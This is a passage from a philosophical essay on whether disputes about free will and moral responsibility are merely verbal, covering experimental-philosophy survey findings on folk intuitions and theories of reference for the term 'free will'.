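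A better candidate is "The adviser has no legitimate complaint about his fine." Dennett would agree, because he thinks competent adults have accepted such conditions in return for political freedom. A skeptic may reply that the adviser is being fined for greed he did not choose. Dennett and Caruso disagree in the same way in *Tufts Now* about the men who started the civil war in Lebanon. Caruso emphasises their bad luck in being born where sectarian violence was normal. Dennett answers that luck "doesn't swallow everything" and asks whether they rose to the occasion. If Dennett and Caruso agreed about when unlucky people may complain, they would be much closer to agreeing about desert.

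But not all skeptics would side with Caruso on this. Vilhauer, who denies free will, bases just punishment on what offenders would consent to, which is close to Dennett's point about accepting the rules. Dennett's dispute with Vilhauer may therefore be almost entirely verbal, even if his dispute with Caruso is not.

### Morris's criterion

Morris proposes a simpler test, which is to count a disagreement between a compatibilist and an incompatibilist as verbal whenever the compatibilist uses "moral responsibility" in a sense other than Pereboom's basic desert sense. By this test, Dennett's disagreement with every skeptic is verbal. So is any disagreement over what Morris calls weak compatibilism, the view that people in a deterministic world can act on their own conscious decisions without undue coercion. He expects virtually all incompatibilists to accept this view.

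Pereboom offers some support for this in his reply to Dennett. He says that after a quarter of a century in the field, he cannot think of one clear example of someone who denies free will in Dennett's sense. He would therefore be surprised that so many respondents to the 2009 PhilPapers Survey denied free will if they had understood it as Dennett does. He adds that he would be a compatibilist himself by Dennett's definition.

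Yet in the same reply Pereboom says that he differs from Dennett on a key point, because he rejects every kind of desert, not just the basic kind. He suspects that the penalties Dennett calls deserved are really incentives, and therefore not deserved. Four years later, in his foreword to *Just Deserts*, he answers this objection on Dennett's behalf, drawing on the comparison with sport and the two-level view of punishment to say that it arguably makes sense to call such penalties deserved. He had become more willing to let others use the word without changing his mind about what the penalties were for, which suggests that this part of the disagreement was indeed verbal.

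As a general rule, though, Morris's criterion counts too many disputes as merely verbal. It covers only how the compatibilist uses one expression, while Chalmers looks for anything else the two parties disagree about. A compatibilist might use "responsible" for the capacity to respond to reasons and also believe that wrongdoers deserve, in the basic sense, to suffer. His dispute with Pereboom would be only partly verbal. Another compatibilist might accept Wallace's account of when blame is fair and say nothing about basic desert, but a skeptic who thought such blame unfair would still disagree with him about fairness. Morris says that anyone who doubts his diagnosis must provide a better account of what the debate is about, and McKenna's discussion of fairness partly provides one.

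### Balaguer on questions about words

Mark Balaguer, in *A Dialogue on Free Will*, goes further than Chalmers. He thinks that whether free will is compatible with determinism is a semantic question, whoever is arguing about it. He replaces "free will" with a list of carefully defined kinds of freedom. Hume-freedom is roughly the ability to do as one chooses, Frankfurt-freedom is what Frankfurt's theory describes, and libertarian-freedom requires indeterminism by definition. Philosophers can add other kinds to the list. Most of these kinds are obviously either compatible or incompatible with determinism. The remaining question is which kind "free will" refers to, and theories of reference differ about how to answer it.

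Balaguer contrasts this with the question of which kinds of freedom people actually have. He thinks we obviously have Hume-freedom, but that whether we have libertarian-freedom depends on torn decisions like Ralph's choice between Mayberry and New York. Such a decision can be free in the libertarian sense only if the options were about equally probable at that moment, given the whole state of the world and the laws of nature. Neuroscientists have not yet found good evidence either way. If we knew whether people have each kind of freedom on the list, he says, we would know all the metaphysically interesting facts about human decisions, and would not know only how to define a term.

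The Consequence Argument is supposed to prove incompatibilism, so it seems to be a counterexample to the claim that the dispute is merely verbal. Balaguer thinks its success depends on what "having a choice" means. In his example, Jay orders chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla in a deterministic world. The argument's first premise is that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws of nature, which together entail Jay's order. Its second premise is that if nobody has a choice about them, Jay has no choice about his order.

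Older compatibilists took having a choice about something to mean that one would have made it false if one had chosen to. On this reading, the first premise is true but the second is false, because Jay would have got vanilla if he had chosen it. On the incompatibilist's reading, both premises are true. Balaguer admits that the premises sound right, and that this is some evidence that incompatibilists have understood the words correctly. But most of us have compatibilist intuitions about other cases, so he concludes that the ordinary concept of free will is "something of a mess". In his view, we could make it precise in a compatibilist or an incompatibilist way, and there is no determinate fact about whether free will is compatible with determinism.

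He says the same about moral responsibility. One kind requires libertarian-freedom, another requires only Hume-freedom, and so on, and the ordinary concept does not determine which of them is moral responsibility.

Balaguer's argument is less convincing about moral responsibility than about free will. Suppose we agree that the adviser has Hume-responsibility and lacks libertarian-responsibility. The client may still ask whether Hume-responsibility is enough to make her resentment fair, or to justify a fine that deters nobody, and that is not a question about what a word refers to. Balaguer claims only that answering the compatibility question would teach us nothing about the nature of human decisions. He may well be right, but we would still need to decide how to treat people who make bad decisions.

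### Does everyone mean the same thing?

Van Inwagen would reject Balaguer's list from the start. In a passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), he says that a person has free will if very often, when they have to choose between incompatible courses of action, they are able to carry out each of them. According to Peped, van Inwagen regards "free will", "compatibilist free will" and "libertarian free will" as names for the same thing. On his view, compatibilists and incompatibilists agree about what free will is and disagree about whether anyone could have it in a deterministic world. Similarly, two doctors may disagree about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy while sharing the same concept of safety.

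Balaguer would reply that "able" is just as unclear as "free will". But van Inwagen need not accept that every theory of ability gives the word a new meaning. The older compatibilist analysis, for instance, gives the wrong answer about people with overwhelming compulsions, so a compatibilist who proposes it may be mistaken about the same ability that everyone else is discussing.

This is a good reply to Balaguer, but it does not prove that the dispute is substantive. The two people who argued about Sue also used "lie" with the same meaning, and one of them was mistaken about that meaning. Two philosophers may be in the same position if they agree about what the adviser would have done in every possible situation, and about what his past and the laws of nature left open, but disagree only about whether he was "able" to tell the truth.

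Van Inwagen's claim also does not fit everyone in the debate. Pereboom says he uses "free will" for the control required for desert, and Dennett says he uses it for a capacity worth wanting. Neither definition matches van Inwagen's. The claim is most plausible for philosophers who, like van Inwagen, argue about what people are able to do.

### Is desert a bedrock concept?

Chalmers's method has one exception. A Kantian and a consequentialist may disagree about whether an action is right. If they drop "right", they can argue about whether people ought to do it. If they also drop "ought" and all other moral words, they may agree about every other feature of the action and be unable to state their disagreement. That would not show that the dispute was verbal, because they may just lack the words to express it. Chalmers calls a concept bedrock if people can have real disagreements involving it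 that they cannot clarify in more basic terms. His candidates include consciousness and certain moral uses of "ought".

Chalmers doubts that "free" belongs on the list of bedrock concepts. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, the slides for a talk, he groups it with "physicalism" and "semantic", whose meaning people can usually explain in other words. But he suggests that the disputes between the Strawsons and between Smart and Pereboom rest on a bedrock concept of moral responsibility. Desert might be a bedrock concept too. When Dennett asks what basic desert adds to the everyday kind, a believer in basic desert could answer that nobody can explain it in other terms, just as nobody can explain "ought" that way.

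Anyone could defend a verbal dispute as substantive by claiming that the disputed concept is bedrock. Two people who disagreed only about whether to call Pluto a planet could say this about the concept of a planet. Chalmers says such claims are rarely plausible, but admits he has no foolproof test for them. A concept is more likely to be bedrock if it resists analysis and keeps turning up when people analyse other concepts.

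Desert partly fails this test, because philosophers have had some success in analysing it. Menges explains basic desert in terms of a forfeited claim not to be blamed and a positive reason to blame. The sentence "He should suffer even if no good comes of it" also expresses much of what Pereboom and Fischer disagree about without using the word "desert". The bedrock concept may therefore be "should" or "reason", and desert may be explained in terms of it.

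But the sentence about suffering leaves something out. Someone might believe that a god has commanded all liars to suffer, for no purpose. She would accept that the adviser should suffer even though no good comes of it, but she might still think he doesn't deserve to. We can try to exclude this case by adding that the lie itself must make his suffering appropriate, but then "appropriate" has to mean something very close to "deserved".

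If desert is bedrock, that does not make Dennett's dispute with Caruso substantive, since both deny that anyone has basic desert. It would matter more to Balaguer's argument. Chalmers points out that people can share a bedrock concept and still apply it very differently. One community might say that only human beings are conscious and another that flies are too, without meaning different things by "conscious". If the same is true of desert, our conflicting intuitions about it do not show that the concept is indeterminate, because some of them may be wrong.

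## What ordinary people mean by free will and responsibility

If a compatibilist and an incompatibilist disagree only about what "free will" means, they can find out how people use the term. Philosophers on both sides used to claim that common sense supported them, without checking. Robert Kane wrote that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists", while William Lycan called compatibilism the default position. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) collected such claims and began to test them with surveys, a method known as experimental philosophy.

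Balaguer thinks surveys are a legitimate way to find out what "free will" means, but not whether people have libertarian freedom, just as we couldn't find out whether Alpha Centauri has planets by polling people. Surveys also cannot show that blame is fair, since a whole population might be used to blaming people unfairly.

How people use "free will" matters because most philosophers want a theory of freedom that bears on ordinary beliefs about responsibility. If their theory conflicts with those beliefs, they should at least explain why people are mistaken. Usage would not matter if "free will" were a purely technical term. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues point out that logicians, for example, have no reason to ask the public about validity.

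### Jeremy and the supercomputer

Researchers cannot simply ask people whether free will is compatible with determinism. In early surveys, Nahmias and colleagues found that many people took "determinism" to mean the opposite of free will. They therefore described a deterministic world without using the word. In their story, scientists discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that can deduce the whole future from these laws and the present state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at six o'clock one evening in 2195, and he does.

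The researchers asked undergraduates who had not studied the problem to suppose that this could happen, though most thought it impossible. Sixteen of 21 students (76 percent) said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In a separate group, 15 of 18 (83 percent) said he was blameworthy. In a version where he instead saved a child from a burning building, 16 of 18 said he deserved praise.

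Students were less consistent about whether he could have done otherwise. Two-thirds said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 38 percent said he could have chosen not to save the child. Some may have agreed with Fischer that people can be responsible without alternatives, at least for good deeds. But each percentage comes from just 21 students.

The students may have noticed only that the computer could predict Jeremy's actions, not that earlier events caused them. A second story therefore described identical twins whose genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. Each twin finds a wallet. Fred, raised by a selfish family, keeps it, and Barney, raised by a kind one, returns it. Of 34 students, 76 percent said that both acted of their own free will. In another group, 60 percent blamed Fred and 64 percent praised Barney.

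The researchers, two compatibilists and two incompatibilists, argued only that incompatibilists can no longer assume that common sense supports their view. They did not conclude that most people are compatibilists.

### A general question and a vivid murder

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) got the opposite answer by asking a more general question. They described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so given the past, John had to decide to have French fries. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. More than 90 percent of the students thought Universe B was more like ours.

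The researchers then asked some students whether a person in Universe A could be "fully morally responsible" for their actions, and 86 percent said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside to be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 percent said Bill was fully morally responsible. When the researchers shortened the story to one sentence, the figure fell to 50 percent, still far higher than for the general question.

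Nichols and Knobe suspected that most people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but that strong emotion stops them from applying it to Bill. To test this, they compared a particular rapist with a particular tax cheat. According to *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024), 64 percent of participants said the rapist could be fully responsible in Universe A, but only 23 percent said this of the tax cheat. In Universe B, the figures were 95 and 89 percent.

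Later evidence weakens the emotional explanation. Florian Cova and colleagues presented vivid cases to patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions, and the patients still gave compatibilist answers. In a meta-analysis, Adam Feltz and Cova confirmed that people respond differently to general questions and particular cases. But across 30 published and unpublished studies that varied the emotional content, emotion had only a small effect.

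Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson explain both answers without treating either as a mistake. They think people hold someone responsible for an event when they see that person's motives as an important part of its explanation. The description of Universe A starts with the beginning of the universe and hardly mentions motives, whereas Bill's motive is central to his story.

### The murder in twenty countries

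Both patterns occur outside the United States. Inarimori and colleagues report that when researchers asked people in four countries the general question about Universe A, most gave the incompatibilist answer: 75 percent in the United States, 72 percent in India, 68 percent in Colombia and 63 percent in Hong Kong.

Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages about particular cases. About half read a version of Bill's story, set in a deterministic universe. The rest read a version of Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black, in which a man called Martin decides on his own to kill his friend Adam.

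The researchers excluded participants who misunderstood the stories. Of the rest, 82 percent said that Martin acted freely, and his average blameworthiness rating was 5.9 on a seven-point scale. So many non-philosophers share Frankfurt's judgement about Jones. Participants were more willing to blame Bill than to call him free. Only 47 percent said that he acted freely, but his average ratings were 4.67 for blame and 5.04 for deserved punishment, both above the midpoint of 4.

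In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, participants generally considered Martin freer and more blameworthy than Bill. Participants in several Asian countries, including China and India, blamed the two men about equally. The researchers suggest that people there tend to attribute behaviour to circumstances, so they care less whether an action ultimately originates in the agent. This explanation is tentative because the stories also differ in length and in the murderers' motives.

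Participants who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were slightly less likely to say that Bill acted freely (a correlation of −0.16). This may encourage incompatibilists, but skill at such puzzles does not make someone an authority on what "free" means.

### Does determinism seem to bypass deliberation?

Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray argue that many people who give incompatibilist answers have misunderstood determinism. These people think it means that deliberation has no effect on what people do, so that the adviser, for example, would have lied whether or not he wanted a bonus. Compatibilists agree that he would not be responsible in that case, so people who deny responsibility for this reason have not rejected compatibilism.

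Inarimori and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nahmias and Murray asked people to rate their agreement with claims such as that a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing. People agreed with these claims more often after reading a general description of a deterministic universe than after reading a story about a particular crime. The more they agreed, the less free will and responsibility they ascribed, with a correlation of about −0.73.

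One of the statements was that a person in Universe A has no control over what they do. An incompatibilist might agree because the person does not control the past that led to their decisions, and still think that those decisions have effects. Björnsson and Pereboom have objected to the wording of the bypassing statements for this kind of reason.

David Rose and Shaun Nichols suggested that the causation runs the other way, with people first deciding that nobody in Universe A is free and then inferring that decisions there are useless. Their statistical model of the answers fitted this account better. But when Murray and Nahmias rewrote the stories to make clear that deliberation still matters, participants made the bypassing mistake less often and ascribed more freedom and responsibility to the agents. An experiment that changes people's understanding is usually better evidence about causes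 than a model of correlations, though the new wording may also have drawn attention to the agents' motives.

Bypassing probably explains some incompatibilist answers, but it is unclear how many. Björnsson found that even after he allowed for bypassing, people gave more incompatibilist answers to a general question than to a particular case. Cova replies that this difference could remain even if bypassing were the whole explanation, because the ratings measure people's beliefs imperfectly.

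### Do compatibilist answers rest on a mistake?

Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues argue in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* that people who give compatibilist answers often read indeterminism into a deterministic story. They asked participants how likely Jeremy, a character in the story, was to do something other than what a supercomputer had predicted. The correct answer was zero. According to Inarimori and colleagues, 79 percent of people who read about a particular person gave a compatibilist answer, but only 27 percent did so and also put the chance of a different action at zero.

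Some of the others may have doubted the computer rather than determinism. In any case, this mistake, known as intrusion, cannot explain why people are more compatibilist about particular crimes, because it was more common with general descriptions of human behaviour.

Feltz and Melissa Millan suspect that many people would call an agent free no matter what. In *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015), they found that people generally distinguish determinism from fatalism, on which an event will happen whatever anyone does, but that many still judge a person who is fated to act to be free. In one of their stories, God's knowledge makes it impossible for John not to kill his wife. But the story does not say that John's wishes played no part. When James Andow and Cova stated explicitly that an agent's wishes played no part, most people denied that the agent was free or responsible.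 So people's compatibilism has roughly the limits that compatibilist philosophers would set.

People may also want to protect their belief in responsibility. In Clark, Winegard and Baumeister's *Forget the Folk* (2019), participants who had read an argument for determinism were more likely than those who had read one for indeterminism to say that free will is compatible with determinism. If people adjust their view of what free will requires to fit what they have just read, their answers are a poor guide to a fixed meaning of the term.

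### How many people understand the stories?

Researchers usually check whether participants can repeat a basic fact about a story. In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Samuel Murray and Dykhuis also asked people who had passed such a check to rate four more statements, designed to detect bypassing, fatalism or intrusion. Of 585 people, 81 percent agreed with at least one statement that the researchers counted as a mistake. When the researchers averaged each person's answers instead, 70 percent still failed.

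They also repeated earlier questions, as did Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer in *Do People Understand Determinism?* The answers about Jeremy held up well, but those about Universe A did not.

| | Original study | Nadelhoffer and colleagues | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Jeremy was blameworthy or responsible | 83% | 80% | 86% |
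| People in Universe A can be responsible or blameworthy | 14% | 58% | 51% |
| Universe B is more like ours | Over 90% | 51% | 60% |

Neither replication was exact. The researchers recruited people online rather than at a university, and they left out the word "fully". That omission may matter, because someone might think that people in Universe A can be responsible, but not fully responsible. Still, the results changed too much for anyone to cite the original 86 percent as the settled view of ordinary people.

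The natural next step is to look only at people who understood determinism. Murray and colleagues tested 556 people on seven stories, but only 16 made none of the three mistakes. They could, however, examine everyone who avoided both bypassing and intrusion, since the fatalism mistake seemed to make little difference to the answers. On a seven-point scale, with 4 as the neutral point, the average ratings were as follows:

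| | Free will | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bypassing nor intrusion | 4.16 | 5.39 |
| Bypassing only | 2.69 | 3.61 |
| Intrusion only | 5.26 | 5.64 |
| Both | 5.31 | 5.38 |

People who avoided both mistakes were on average neutral about free will, but they clearly accepted responsibility. They sound rather like semicompatibilists.

But philosophers defend some of these supposed mistakes. The statement that it was not up to Jeremy whether to rob the bank counts as bypassing, but an incompatibilist could believe it for the reasons van Inwagen gives in the Consequence Argument. Earlier compatibilists believed that someone like John could have decided not to have French fries even though his decision was "completely caused", which counts as intrusion. Excluding everyone who agrees with such statements may remove people who understood determinism and held one of these views.

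The researchers reply that people who agreed with the doubtful statements tended to agree with clearer ones too. This is convincing for intrusion, where answers to the four statements were very consistent, but less convincing for bypassing in Universe A, where answers were less consistent. The rate of misunderstanding is therefore probably lower than 81 percent, though still high enough to make the earlier percentages unreliable.

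Training might help. Oisín Deery and colleagues taught participants about determinism and let them continue only after they had answered questions about it correctly. Balaguer cautions that people who learn enough philosophy to handle these thought experiments may no longer use the words as they did before.

### Manipulation and desert

In pilot studies, Nahmias and colleagues described a man like Pereboom's Professor Plum, whose brain others had manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Almost all participants judged that he was neither free nor responsible.

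This is awkward for hard-liners such as McKenna, who hold that Plum's responsibility is an open question. But Nahmias and colleagues conclude, against Pereboom, that people apparently do not think determinism is just like covert manipulation, since most called Jeremy free. Pereboom could accept this, since he uses his series of cases to persuade people that the two are alike, not to report what they already think. A survey that asks about each case separately cannot show whether he succeeds.

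Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment by Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley in which kidnappers give a man a drug that makes him unable to disobey, then order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along, and Frankfurt would agree that this matters. But even then participants rated his responsibility low, so most people did not think that wanting to do it was enough. Plum is a harder case because he can still respond to reasons.

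None of these experiments isolates basic desert. Hannikainen and colleagues asked how much punishment Bill deserved, but someone could choose a high number because they think harsh sentences deter murderers. The closest evidence comes from studies in the 1980s by Wayne Viney and colleagues, who found that students they classed as determinists were no less likely than others to give retributive reasons for punishment. Those students may have believed in something like basic desert despite their determinism. But Nichols and Knobe warn that the questionnaire may have classed some indeterminists as determinists.

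### One concept, two or an indeterminate one?

People largely agree about manipulation and about Frankfurt's example, so they seem to share much of what they mean by "free" and "responsible". They disagree about determinism, and the same person may answer differently in different settings. Nichols, in *Folk intuitions on free will*, reports that people treat responsibility as compatible with determinism in some contexts and incompatible in others.

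One explanation is that people have two concepts of responsibility, much as "go round" has two meanings in the story of the squirrel. If so, they should be able to say that Bill is responsible in one sense and not in another. Nichols and Knobe told 19 people that the two common answers conflict and asked which they would keep. Ten kept the general claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the judgement that Bill is. Their choices suggest that they had a single concept, but they may have chosen one answer only because the researchers had called the two inconsistent and had not offered a third option.

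A better reason to doubt the two-concept view is that people also answer general and particular questions differently when the questions aren't about responsibility. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people tend to accept a sceptical argument about knowledge when he states it in general terms and to reject it when he applies it to a particular case. The difference in people's answers about responsibility therefore need not come from an ambiguity specific to the word "responsible".

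People might instead share a single concept that has a definite implication about determinism, but get confused when they apply it. In a comment on *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a 2025 post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Samuel Murray says that he and his colleagues have found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. Participants could be misapplying a definite concept, but they could also be inconsistent because everyday use of the concept has never required them to settle whether it is compatible with determinism. People decide every day whether someone was coerced or deceived, but they hardly ever consider whether the distant past and the laws of nature fixed what that person did.

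The evidence best fits the view that the ordinary concept of free will is indeterminate, as Balaguer suspects. The evidence on "responsible" leans towards compatibilism, at least when people think about a particular wrongdoer. The two concepts may also be less closely linked than philosophers assume. Inarimori and colleagues cite experiments in which describing an agent's deliberation made people think him more responsible but less free. Defining free will as whatever control responsibility requires, as philosophers sometimes do, may be useful, but it probably doesn't capture what most people mean.

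## What the term refers to, and how to choose a definition

Suppose most people think a free choice must be undetermined, and nobody ever makes such a choice. The survey evidence leaves the first claim in doubt, but if both are true, a common belief about free will is false. This may seem to imply that there is no free will.

Finding that people were wrong about something does not always show that it does not exist. Chemists once thought that burning wood and rusting metal gave off a substance called phlogiston, but later concluded that there was no such substance. People also used to think that whales were fish, and when they learned that whales are mammals, they kept the word and corrected the belief. Eliminativists think free will is like phlogiston and does not exist, while preservationists think it is like whales and exists but differs from what people believed.

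In *Free Will Eliminativism*, Caruso (2015) describes a similar disagreement about beliefs. Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that the everyday theory of the mind is so mistaken that beliefs don't exist. William Lycan thought that even if much of the theory is wrong, we have only been wrong about what beliefs are like. They disagreed partly because they had different accounts of how words come to refer to things.

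### Two accounts of reference

Stich relied on David Lewis's descriptive account of the terms in a theory:

1. People use a word in making a set of claims, such as the claims chemists made about phlogiston.
2. Some of these claims are essential, and together they describe what the word is supposed to stand for.
3. The word refers to whatever fits that description.
4. If nothing fits it, the word refers to nothing.

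If being undetermined is essential to the common description of free will, and no choice is undetermined, then "free will" refers to nothing, just like "phlogiston". A less strict version of the account requires only that enough of the claims in the description be true, so "free will" might still refer to something even if one of them is false.

Lycan preferred the causal-historical account, which comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam:

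1. Someone introduces a word by pointing to examples, as when a person points at some water and says, "Let's call stuff like that 'water'." Philosophers call this a baptism.
2. The word then applies to everything with the same underlying nature as the examples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is.
3. Other people pick up the word, mean to use it for the same thing, and pass it on.
4. So people at the end of the chain can refer to something even if they are badly mistaken about it.

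A baptism can also fail to name anything. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, imagines that the chemist Johann Becher introduced "phlogiston" by pointing at a pile of rust and at the smoke from a fire. She thinks he would have named nothing, because the two have nothing suitable in common. This is not obvious, since rusting and burning are both forms of oxidation. Becher fails only if he meant to name a substance given off in both, rather than a process they share. So someone who introduces a word by pointing may also need some idea of what sort of thing it names.

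### Robot cats and Martian controllers

Putnam imagined discovering that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought we should then say that cats are robots, not that there are no cats, because "cat" applies to whatever is of the same kind as the things people have been calling cats.

Heller (1996) applied this idea to free action in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*. If "free action" works like "cat", people introduced the term by pointing to ordinary examples, such as someone choosing what to eat. If determinism is true, those examples were determined, so some determined actions are free. Philosophers usually test compatibilist theories by looking for counterexamples, such as a manipulated agent who meets a theory's conditions but still seems unfree. On Heller's view, such a counterexample may show that the theory misdescribes our concept of free action, but the theory may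 still be right about what free action is.

His argument does not prove compatibilism. If the original examples were undetermined, being undetermined might be part of their underlying nature, and then determined actions would not be free. Turner (2013), in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*, explains that arguments of this type aim to show that free will is secure from determinism, meaning that discovering that determinism is true would give us no reason to doubt that people act freely.

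Van Inwagen had already criticised an older argument of this type, and Russell Daw and Torin Alter used his criticism against Heller. Suppose Martians put a device in every newborn's brain and use it to control everything the person thinks and does. Then the actions people pointed to when they introduced the term were under Martian control, so by Heller's reasoning some actions under Martian control are free. But if we discovered these Martians, we would surely conclude that nobody had ever acted freely.

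Turner answers by comparing "free" with "solid". Most people would say that a solid object has no empty space in it. Physicists have found that tables and bricks are largely empty space, but few people conclude that they are not solid. If we discovered instead that every object is a thin shell around a vacuum, and that a demon instantly covers the cut with a new surface whenever someone cuts one open, we should conclude that nothing is solid. Real bricks still count as solid because they behave much as we expected solid things to, but the demon's bricks are too unlike anything we had in mind.

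Turner thinks that Martian control is also too far from our idea of free action, but that determinism probably is not. People developed that idea in dealing with one another, where it mattered whether someone had been coerced or manipulated, but not whether particles behaved deterministically. He grants that the answer would change if most people were disposed to stop calling anyone free once they learned that determinism was true. He doubts that they are, because most participants in the early surveys called Jeremy free. Even van Inwagen has said that if he learned that determinism was true, he would give up incompatibilism and keep believing in free will.

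Pereboom would object that no difference between manipulation and determinism matters to desert. Turner can reply that a difference between them matters to the meaning of "free", because part of the word's function is to pick out manipulated people. This is a good reply about the word, but it leaves open whether a manipulated murderer and an ordinary one differ in what they deserve, which is Pereboom's question.

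### Free actions as a natural kind

Daw and Alter also doubted that "free" names a natural kind. Oisín Deery has tried to show that it does. In *Reference and Free Will*, he argues that the concept of a free action refers to something if and only if the standard examples of free action form a natural kind. Since they plausibly do, he concludes that free actions plausibly exist.

The second premise would be hard to defend if every natural kind had a single hidden essence, as water does. Deery's *Naturally Free Action* (2021) relies on a different theory, on which a kind can be a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Members of a biological species, for example, share many features because of their common descent, though an individual may lack some of them. Deery thinks that people usually act freely when they exercise a cluster of capacities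 that are suitably related to one another and to the world, even if their beliefs about free will are false.

Deery also believes he can answer the objection about the Martians. In work with Eddy Nahmias, he argues that the source of a manipulated person's action lies in the manipulator's intentions. Determinism alone does not place an action's source outside the agent, because distant causes need not explain an ordinary action better than the agent's own features do.

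If Deery is right, free will exists in a sense that can help scientists explain behaviour. Few skeptics would deny that people have the capacities this sense involves. Pereboom himself relies on them when he says that only those who can respond to reasons are suitable partners for a moral conversation. A natural kind can be real and useful to science without making anyone deserve anything, so Deery's argument is much stronger against the claim that free will does not exist than against hard incompatibilism.

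### Nichols on letting both sides speak truly

Shaun Nichols thinks that neither account of reference is right for every use of "free will". In experiments with Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon, he found evidence that people interpret words for natural kinds descriptively in some sentences and causal-historically in others. Nichols takes Galen Strawson, who says that free will does not exist, to mean that nothing fits the common description. He takes Vargas, who says that free will is not what we thought, to be talking about something real that people have misdescribed, so both can be right. Nichols calls this a discretionary view because practical interests can help us decide which way to use the term.

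A review of Nichols's book *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this affects only how people talk. Nichols defends moral anger and retribution, and he would still blame people in much the same way even when he says that free will does not exist, whereas an eliminativist like Caruso wants to change how people blame each other.

The reviewer also doubts that Nichols is justified in saying free will does not exist, even in the descriptive sense. Nichols argues that people believe their choices are undetermined because they look inward, find no determining causes and wrongly assume they would have noticed any. This shows that the belief is unjustified, but it could still be true. To say that nothing fits the common description, Nichols has to assume that people lack libertarian free will.

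### Caruso's argument that the term fails either way

Caruso accepts for the sake of argument that "free will" is ambiguous in the way Nichols describes and that the common idea of it is mistaken. It follows directly that the term refers to nothing on a strict descriptive account, and he argues that the same is true on the causal-historical account.

The first users of "whale" could point to a whale, but it is less clear what the first users of "free will" could have pointed to. Caruso suggests that they had in mind the experience of acting freely. Kripke similarly thought that "pain" gets its reference from how pain feels. Caruso asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as we do but always feel as if someone else were moving them, like Ouija board users who purposefully push the pointer from letter to letter but sincerely deny doing it. If all action felt like that, he thinks, nobody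 would have come up with the idea of free will.

Caruso considers two other possible targets. One is responsiveness to reasons, but he thinks this is too narrow to capture how people saw themselves before science, when many probably believed they had immaterial souls. The other is the practice of praise and punishment. But according to the philosopher Tamler Sommers, this practice varies greatly, and some societies have allowed people to avenge a murder by killing an innocent relative of the murderer. Caruso doubts that one kind of control underlies all such practices.

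If the experience of acting freely is one of making undetermined choices, and nobody makes such choices, the experience is an illusion. In that case, the first people to use the term "free will" were trying to name something that did not exist.

McCormick replies that on the causal-historical account, what people believed about their examples should not matter. They may have experienced ordinary abilities, such as weighing reasons, and mistakenly thought them undetermined. Caruso reintroduces the descriptive account by insisting that they meant to name libertarian free will.

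This reply is incomplete if a baptism requires some idea of what one is naming, as Becher's case suggests. Caruso may then appeal to what the first users had in mind. But that works only if the libertarian part of the experience was essential, and Deery reports that participants described the experience in libertarian terms in some experiments and in compatibilist terms in others. Deery thinks the experience can be partly accurate even if determinism is true.

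McCormick's other reply is more convincing. Even if the first attempt to name free will failed, people can try again by attaching the term to a closely related kind of control that humans do have, as long as they admit that they are changing the subject. An eliminativist might ask why they should reuse the old term instead of inventing a new one. We can't answer that with a theory of reference, because the question is about what we have reason to do with a word.

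### Arguing about a word by using it

People often argue about how to use a word without talking about the word itself. Two sports fans may agree about how fast a racehorse runs and how hard it trains, and still disagree about whether it is an athlete. If each is recommending a way to use "athlete", they are engaged in what Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, call a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers use a term in conflicting ways to express their views about how people should use it. The fans could look up how English speakers actually use "athlete" in a dictionary, but that wouldn't settle how people ought to use it.

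How much a definition matters depends on the word and the setting. Two officials may agree about exactly what waterboarding involves but disagree about whether it is torture. If the law bans torture, it may matter a great deal which of them prevails. Scientists who argue about what counts as a fish may want a category that matches real divisions in nature, while a government may want one that suits its fishing regulations. When people argue about whether something is a sandwich just to pass the time, there may be no better or worse answer.

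Dennett and Caruso agree about much of what people can do, so they may be negotiating in this way when they argue about free will. When Dennett says that the adviser who lied to his client has free will, he may be recommending that we use the term for a capacity worth wanting. When Caruso denies it, he may be recommending that we keep the term for the control that basic desert requires. This reading is less plausible for van Inwagen, because he thinks he is describing what people are able to do.

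Settling the compatibility question could affect how people treat one another even if, as Balaguer argues in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, it would tell us almost nothing about how they make decisions. If a regulator may fine only advisers who acted of their own free will, the definition of free will determines who can be fined. The answer can also influence what people infer. Those who hear that there is no free will may conclude, as many survey participants apparently did, that deliberation makes no difference to what people do, while those who hear that free will exists may conclude that criminals deserve to suffer. Neither conclusion follows from what Caruso or Dennett means by free will, but each gives people a reason to care whose view prevails.

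### Sparing wrongdoers or doing justice to victims

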